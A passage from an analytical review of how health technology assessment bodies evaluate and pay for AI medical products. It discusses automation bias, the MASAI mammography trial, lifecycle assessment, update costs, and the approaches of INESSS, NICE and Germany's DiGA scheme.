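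### Automation bias and hype

Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues think that enthusiasm for AI weakens the demand for better evidence. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a result because a machine produced it. They argue that a clinician who disagrees with an algorithm may have to justify the disagreement with far more data than the algorithm used. AI's image as an advanced technology also makes careful testing seem less necessary, and companies can raise money by promising future benefits before they have a product that helps anyone. However, in one survey cited in the review, half of the American health care decision-makers expected AI both to improve medicine and to fall short of the hype.

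Most of this rests on commentary. The review contains no experiment showing that hype led a hospital or an HTA body to accept weaker evidence. Lin and colleagues found that 32 per cent of devices cleared from 2021 onwards had a peer-reviewed publication, compared with 44 per cent of earlier ones. This does not necessarily mean that standards fell, because researchers had had less time to publish on the newer devices, and the share with data available online rose from under 2 per cent to 28 per cent.

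Financial incentives may explain the lack of evidence as much as hype does. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors reward start-ups for FDA clearance and that insurers may cover cleared devices without proof that patients benefit. Such a company has little reason to pay for a large trial, even if nobody involved overestimates AI.

Clinicians who defer to an algorithm (automation bias) will repeat some of its mistakes, and those who distrust it will ignore some of its good advice. A study that scores the algorithm alone on stored images cannot detect either effect. An assessor therefore needs studies that compare clinicians using the product with clinicians working without it.

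### When an algorithm learns from inflated bills

Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues use an example from Alami and colleagues to show how an algorithm could score well and still cost a health system money. In the example, doctors in one region often alter their billing records to enter the best-paid procedure codes, and a developer trains an algorithm on those records to recommend care. The algorithm learns to treat the expensive procedures as normal practice and recommends them, although the doctors may never have performed them. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues call this a tropism effect, meaning that the algorithm steers a health system towards certain habits, including those of other places.

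The usual accuracy test could miss the fault. Developers commonly set aside part of their data for testing, and here the test records would contain the same inflated codes, so the algorithm would score higher the more closely it reproduced them. An assessor could catch the problem by asking where the records came from and checking a sample against what doctors had done.

The example is hypothetical, and the authors name no product that behaved this way. A human analyst who wrote treatment guidelines from the same records could make the same mistake. AI might spread the mistake further, since one vendor could sell the resulting recommendations to hospitals in many countries, including some whose doctors never inflated bills.

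### Whether HTA asks the right questions

Later researchers have examined whether existing HTA methods would reveal such problems. Farah and colleagues screened 775 records, included 78, and sorted them by the nine domains of the HTA core model, which Alami and colleagues had also used. They kept all nine domains and recommended additions, such as regular updates to the clinical evidence and checks on how well a product exchanges data with hospital systems. They also cite an earlier review in which only 9 per cent of studies of AI devices had evaluated safety. Their position on opacity is close to London's, since they accept that an unexplainable algorithm may sometimes be worth using if it performs better.

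Much of the advice from Farah and colleagues, such as comparing a product with standard care and estimating its effect on the budget, is what HTA bodies do for any device. The researchers did not grade the quality of the papers they reviewed, and they illustrated their recommendations with diabetes products but did not fully assess any of them. Their review is better evidence that the core model can accommodate AI than that it has failed.

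Di Bidino, Daugbjerg and colleagues (2024), in *Health technology assessment framework for artificial intelligence-based technologies*, instead surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which participants rate a list of items, see how the group voted and then rate the items again. Forty-six experts, nearly all in Europe, completed both rounds. They rated 65 topics, 45 from the core model and 20 added from the literature on AI. A topic counted as critical if at least 70 per cent of the experts rated it seven or higher out of nine.

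The panel judged 48 topics critical, including 14 of the 20 additions, and Di Bidino and colleagues conclude that the core model is insufficient for AI. But the panel also endorsed 34 of the 45 existing topics, a slightly higher share, so the experts wanted to add topics more than to replace them. The accuracy of the AI model ranked highest, with 98 per cent calling it critical, though accuracy is already a familiar concern in assessing diagnostic tests. Organisational aspects ranked last of all the domains, which is awkward for Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues, who criticise studies for neglecting them.

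The survey is a limited test of whether AI is exceptional. It started from the assumption that AI needs a dedicated framework. Only seven of the 46 participants were HTA experts, and the questionnaire did not define each topic in detail. Participants could also call a topic critical without having to pay anyone to investigate it, as an HTA body must.

In a November 2026 conference abstract, *Advancing the Assessment of Digital Health Innovation*, Barcina, van Haasteren and colleagues catalogued more than 15 AI products for screening and diagnosis that at least two HTA bodies had assessed between 2020 and 2025. The bodies, across six jurisdictions, reached different verdicts on similar data. Some asked for more evidence without explaining what would satisfy them, and a favourable verdict did not clearly lead hospitals to adopt the product.

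The authors work for the trade association MedTech Europe and for device makers including Philips, Siemens Healthineers and Medtronic, which would gain from clearer and easier routes to payment. The abstract does not list the products or the verdicts, so a reader cannot tell whether the bodies disagreed about the evidence or faced different prices and existing care. HTA bodies also disagree about products without AI, but the complaint that requests for evidence are vague is fair.

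### A conventional trial of AI

The Swedish MASAI trial shows that researchers can sometimes test AI much as they would test any other change to a screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a risk score from the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

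The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and the upper limit of 1.18 met that standard.

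Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without. The count is correct, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The other results support AI more strongly. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. These figures imply that about 30 per cent of the women recalled for further tests in the AI group had cancer, compared with about 25 per cent in the standard group.

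A payer would still ask whether some of the extra cancers would never have caused symptoms, because finding those would raise sensitivity without helping the women. A payer would also ask about deaths from breast cancer and the price of the software, which this analysis did not cover. But payers have asked the same questions about mammography itself, and the software's opacity did not prevent the researchers from answering the questions they set out to answer. Because radiologists used the software on real patients, the results already include the effect of any automation bias.

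Breast screening is an unusually good setting for such a trial. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74, so the researchers could recruit over 100,000 of them in 20 months, and the software had one well-defined task. A small company with a tool for a rare disease could not copy this design. Even in breast screening, almost five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the final results. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, and if their vendors have updated the software since 2021, the trial's evidence may already apply less well to the versions in use.

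## Assessing a product throughout its life, and paying for it

AI health technologies can change after an assessment, so Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues want HTA bodies to assess them more than once. They call the current process "rather linear" and propose a lifecycle approach, in which assessors revise their advice as the clinical, economic, social and ethical evidence changes.

They also want regulators and HTA bodies to cooperate more closely, and HTA to keep examining social, cultural and ethical effects, as it already aims to do. Their most ambitious idea is a "global" reform of health technology governance that would allow more scrutiny, though they write only that their findings "hint towards" it. They do not explain whether "global" means worldwide or overall.

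These proposals take up a few sentences of a long article. The authors set no evidence threshold, no interval between reviews, no rule for prices and no payment model, so an HTA official who agreed with the whole article would still have to decide when to reassess a product, what to examine and whose money to use. The authors also ask, without answering, whether regulators or HTA bodies should take on the new concerns, and whether one of them would handle ethical and social questions better. Leaving this unsettled matters because two bodies that cooperate can each assume that the other is watching for changes.

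### How lifecycle assessment works

An international task force of HTA bodies, academics, manufacturers and non-profit organisations has since developed the idea further, for drugs, devices and surgery as well as software. It defines lifecycle assessment as a planned series of linked assessments, for cases where the evidence, the product or its setting may change enough to matter. If an HTA body assesses a product in 2026 and again in 2031, without having planned the second assessment or designed the first to feed into it, that does not count as lifecycle assessment.

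The task force's framework has three parts. Applied to the invented chest X-ray tool described earlier, they might look like this:

1. **Define the decision.** The HTA body asks whether hospitals should keep paying for the tool, given that a radiologist still reads every X-ray within a week.
2. **Put the assessments in order.** It plans a full assessment before purchase, a yearly check of how many CT scans the tool leads to, and another full assessment only if something triggers it.
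3. **Set the triggers.** It decides in advance to look again if same-day CT scans exceed 80 per 1,000 X-rays, or if a hospital changes what the radiologist does.

Version 1 of the tool led to 65 scans per 1,000 X-rays and version 2 to 116, so the yearly check would have caught the update. But it would have missed the hospital's later decision to stop having radiologists read the unflagged X-rays, because the scan rate stayed at 116. Only the trigger for changes to the radiologist's role covers that decision, and it depends on the hospital reporting its own cost-cutting. The scan rate could also rise because the hospital started seeing sicker patients, so somebody would need to find the cause before ordering a full reassessment.

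HTA bodies have an obvious objection, which is that they cannot afford this. Many have the remit and staff for one thorough review of each new product, and every repeat takes assessors away from a product that nobody has assessed yet. The task force accepts that most bodies will have to be selective, and it describes four situations that could justify the extra work:

- The evidence is thin at the first review, for instance after a regulator's accelerated approval of a drug for a rare disease.
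- The product itself may change. The task force treats AI that changes constantly as the extreme case.
- Results depend on practice, as when surgeons learn to use a robot.
- The product disrupts the service around it, or the service changes for other reasons.

It adds that manufacturers, clinicians and other organisations could do part of the work.

This only partly answers the objection. The four situations, interpreted broadly, cover most new devices, and a single AI product could meet all of them, so the list alone would not save much. Any savings must come from the triggers, which let an HTA body run a cheap check regularly and an expensive one rarely. Even then, somebody has to pay for the data, and a vendor that reports on its own product has a reason to find nothing wrong. The task force reached its position by consensus and did not measure what repeated assessments cost.

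The list also counts against AI exceptionalism, because it includes surgical robots, gene therapies and genetic tests as well as AI. An HTA body that built a lifecycle process for any of those three could use much of it for AI.

### What updates add to the price

The update problem that Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues describe also affects whether a product is worth its price. In an invented example, a hospital pays 200,000 euros for a licence and then 30,000 euros for an update in each of the next four years. It spends 320,000 euros over five years, 60 per cent more than the purchase price. A payer that valued the tool's benefits over those five years at 250,000 euros would approve it only if it left out the cost of the updates.

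The hospital could save 120,000 euros by refusing the updates. But the payer probably assumed an up-to-date algorithm when it estimated the benefits, so it could not subtract the cost of the updates without also re-estimating the benefits.

Besides the updates themselves, Hill and colleagues, in their report for NICE, count the continuing costs of testing each update, watching for declining accuracy, handling security risks and retraining staff. These costs usually grow as more hospitals or departments use the product. Many vendors charge by subscription or by use, which may remove the separate bill for updates but makes the total harder to predict. At 6 euros per X-ray, a hospital that reads 10,000 X-rays a year would pay 300,000 euros over five years, or 600,000 if it read twice as many.

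Claims about savings need similar care, because a hospital pays the same salaries even if a tool saves each doctor ten minutes a day. Hill and colleagues want vendors to show what staff do with the saved time, such as seeing more patients, and whether patients benefit.

None of this requires a new kind of economics. Hill and colleagues note that HTA bodies already count follow-up appointments and maintenance when they assess implants. An assessor mostly needs to see the vendor's contract, including what the vendor will charge for updates in year four.

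### When payment depends on the algorithm's advice

Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues also discuss how payment rules could limit treatment choices. A payer could decide to reimburse a treatment only if an AI product recommended it. A doctor and patient who preferred another treatment would then have to pay for it themselves or give it up. The example comes from the 2018 paper by Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen.

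They do not name a payer that has done this. Payers already restrict treatment, for instance by requiring patients to try a cheaper drug first, so the loss of choice is not unique to AI. But a doctor can read a written rule about drugs and argue that it does not fit a patient. An opaque recommendation is harder to argue with, so an algorithm's opacity matters more here than in judging whether the product works.

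Doctors may have financial reasons to resist as well as clinical ones. Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, built an economic model of a payer that switches coverage to AI-based care for some cases, so that providers cannot bill for conventional care in those cases. A provider's gain per case is

s = B − θx

where B is what the provider saves because AI helps with the work, x is the number of paid readings that AI replaces, and θ is the profit on each reading. In their example B can reach 0.25 and θ is 0.5. An AI product that helps with a scan but leaves the paid reading to a radiologist can therefore earn the provider 0.25 per case. If a better version replaces the reading altogether, the provider loses 0.25.

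In the model, providers who can influence coverage support AI that assists them but oppose AI that replaces enough of their paid work. As a result, the payer adopts too little of the more capable AI. If providers can also influence how many human readings the payer requires, the payer adopts more AI but pays for human readings whose health benefits are worth less than their cost.

This is theoretical and depends on how doctors are paid. With a fixed payment per case, an extra reading takes the provider time and brings no extra fee, so providers have an incentive to do too few human checks. The model gives a payer a reason to ask both sides for clinical evidence, but it does not show that doctors who object to a payment rule are wrong about their patients.

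Paying for a product can also spread its use even if it does not help. Fooken and colleagues recall that Medicare, the US public insurer, began paying for computer-aided detection in mammography in 2001. Its use spread, although large studies found it did not make diagnosis more accurate.

### INESSS keeps its usual principles

Until recently, HTA bodies had little guidance written for AI. *Frameworks for assessing digital health technologies* (2026), a review of publications from 2015 to 2024, found 60 frameworks, of which only 2 per cent dealt with technologies such as AI.

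In June 2026, INESSS, the Quebec body where two of the 2021 review's authors worked, published *Assessing the Value of Digital Technologies in Health and Social Services* (Mailhot and Plamondon, 2026). The guide applies the same principles to digital technologies, including AI, as INESSS applies to other interventions. It puts an "N" beside each criterion that needs data specific to digital products. These include algorithm validity, data management, fee models and maintenance costs. Burden of disease, unmet need, clinical benefit and efficiency are not marked.

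INESSS has kept its basic questions but changed some of the evidence it collects to answer them. Its assessors might look at whether an algorithm stays stable across updates, whether there is a version log, what moving to a new version would cost, and whether the vendor is likely to stay in business. They also consider whether patients and professionals can override a recommendation without undue pressure. A payer that paid only when the algorithm's advice was followed would do badly on that criterion.

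The guide is less helpful on when to reassess a product. Mailhot and Plamondon warn that a new version can differ so much from the old one that it is effectively another product, but they do not say at what point INESSS should reassess it.

INESSS lists Isabelle Ganache, who co-wrote the 2021 review, among the directors responsible for the guide. Pascale Lehoux, who co-wrote the 2020 paper by Alami and colleagues, is INESSS's scientific vice-president. People who described AI as a challenge to HTA have therefore since helped to oversee a guide that fits AI into the existing framework. This does not prove that either paper shaped the guide, which draws on a wider literature and on consultations.

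### The advice to NICE, and what NICE has adopted

Hill and colleagues go further than INESSS on products that change. They make 12 recommendations to NICE and sort them into three tiers by how easily NICE could carry them out. These five bear most directly on changing products and their cost:

| Recommendation | What it would involve | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Economic evidence covering the product's life | Estimates allow for updates, changing use and continuing checks | High |
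| Guidance for a specific version, set-up and use | Set triggers, such as a new patient group or more autonomy, reopen the guidance | Moderate |
| Conditional recommendations | The NHS uses the product while evidence accumulates, with criteria for stopping | Moderate |
| Change plans | The plan sets out expected changes, how to test them and whom to tell | Low |
| A full description of the system in use | The vendor specifies the model, its instructions, its data sources and the human checks | Low |

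Hill and colleagues rank version-specific guidance as moderately feasible and a full product description as a longer-term aim, but NICE could hardly limit its guidance to one version and set-up of a clinical copilot without a full description of both. Guidance for a specific version is therefore probably harder than its ranking implies, at least for products with many adjustable parts. The triggers also work only if someone reports the changes. Hill and colleagues suggest that contracts assign this duty, since a manufacturer may not know that a hospital has started using its product differently.

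NICE commissioned these recommendations but does not have to follow them. Its plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, does not mention them. In the plan, NICE says it will work on how to evaluate "dynamic AI products" and define which AI technologies it will assess, so it had not yet settled its approach to the products that worry Hill and colleagues most.

NICE does have experience with simpler products. It has published 17 evaluations of AI medical devices since 2023. It also offers a quicker, lighter assessment for early-stage products, and has used it for five tools that help detect fractures. Citeline's *UK's NICE Outlines Standards That AI and Data-Driven Medtech Should Meet* reports that NICE has extended its evidence standards to adaptive algorithms. But the AI products it has assessed have typically used fixed algorithms, according to the NICE Decision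 Support Unit's *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies ('Frontier AI')*. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that the most common evidence gap classed as essential was a lack of data on effectiveness, which is a problem even for a product that never changes.

England is also changing how it pays for health technology. According to NICE's annual report, a new National HealthTech Access Programme has a funding mandate similar to the one for medicines, so a favourable assessment should bring funding. NICE announced the first two topics in February 2026, and early ones include AI that helps pathologists diagnose breast and prostate cancer. It is too early to judge the results.

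### Germany pays while the evidence comes in

Germany has paid for digital health applications, known as DiGA, through a national scheme since 2020. These are medical apps and web programs that patients use themselves. Some may contain AI, but the scheme does not require it, and the published results cover all the apps together. A doctor or psychotherapist can prescribe an app, or a patient can ask their insurer for it.

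GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of Germany's statutory health insurers, described the rules in its April report. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices examines each application within three months. An app in a lower risk class can join the list on trial before its manufacturer has proved any benefit. The manufacturer then has 12 months, or at most 24, to supply the proof. The manufacturer sets its own price for the first year, and a negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month. If the trial lasts longer than a year, insurers keep paying the original price and claim the difference back later.

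Seventy-four apps had joined the list by the end of 2025, only 14 of them with proof of benefit from the start. Of the 60 that began on trial, 34 had become permanent, 16 had been removed and 10 were still on trial. Patients had activated about 1.6 million prescriptions or approvals, which cost insurers about 400 million euros.

Almost a third of the completed trials ended with the product being removed. A trial is useful only if products can fail it, but insurers paid high prices in the meantime. Manufacturers' own prices averaged 544 euros, while negotiated prices averaged 227 euros per quarter. At those averages, a manufacturer whose trial ran into a second year would owe insurers 317 euros for each prescription in that year. Some manufacturers have become insolvent before repaying. Insurers cannot reclaim the extra cost of first-year prices, which they estimate at 56 million euros.

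Some apps also stayed on trial past the 24-month deadline, for instance because of lawsuits, and insurers had to keep paying for them. NICE would face the same risk with conditional recommendations if it could not enforce its criteria for stopping.

GKV-Spitzenverband wants to abolish the trials and apply negotiated prices from the first day. As the payers' association, it has an interest in lower prices. BVMed, which represents device makers, objects in its *Stellungnahme zum DiGA-Bericht des GKV-Spitzenverbandes 2025* (2026) that looking at costs alone is too narrow because the apps form part of wider treatment. But that does not justify letting a manufacturer set the price before anyone knows whether its app works.

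Germany has since added a form of continuous assessment. *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes rules in force since February 2026. Manufacturers of permanently listed apps must collect quarterly figures on how much patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. The first figures are due in April 2027. Since January 2026, at least 20 per cent of the payment for each app has had to depend on its performance.

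This comes closer to a lifecycle approach than anything Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues spell out, but the data are weak. Patients answer the health and satisfaction questions voluntarily, so those who stopped using an app may not reply. The quarterly figures also lack a comparison group, and patients who report feeling better might have recovered anyway. Manufacturers still need a comparative study to get a permanent place, but one could not tell from the routine figures whether a later version works as well as the one in that study.

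Insurers and manufacturers disagree about prices, but both consider the new system bureaucratic and uninformative. They also object that performance-based payment began more than a year before the first data are due. The rules may change again. In August 2026 the AOK-Bundesverband, which represents a large group of insurers, was still calling for an end to unregulated first-year prices (*Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*, 2026), and in October the German parliament was considering another digital health bill.
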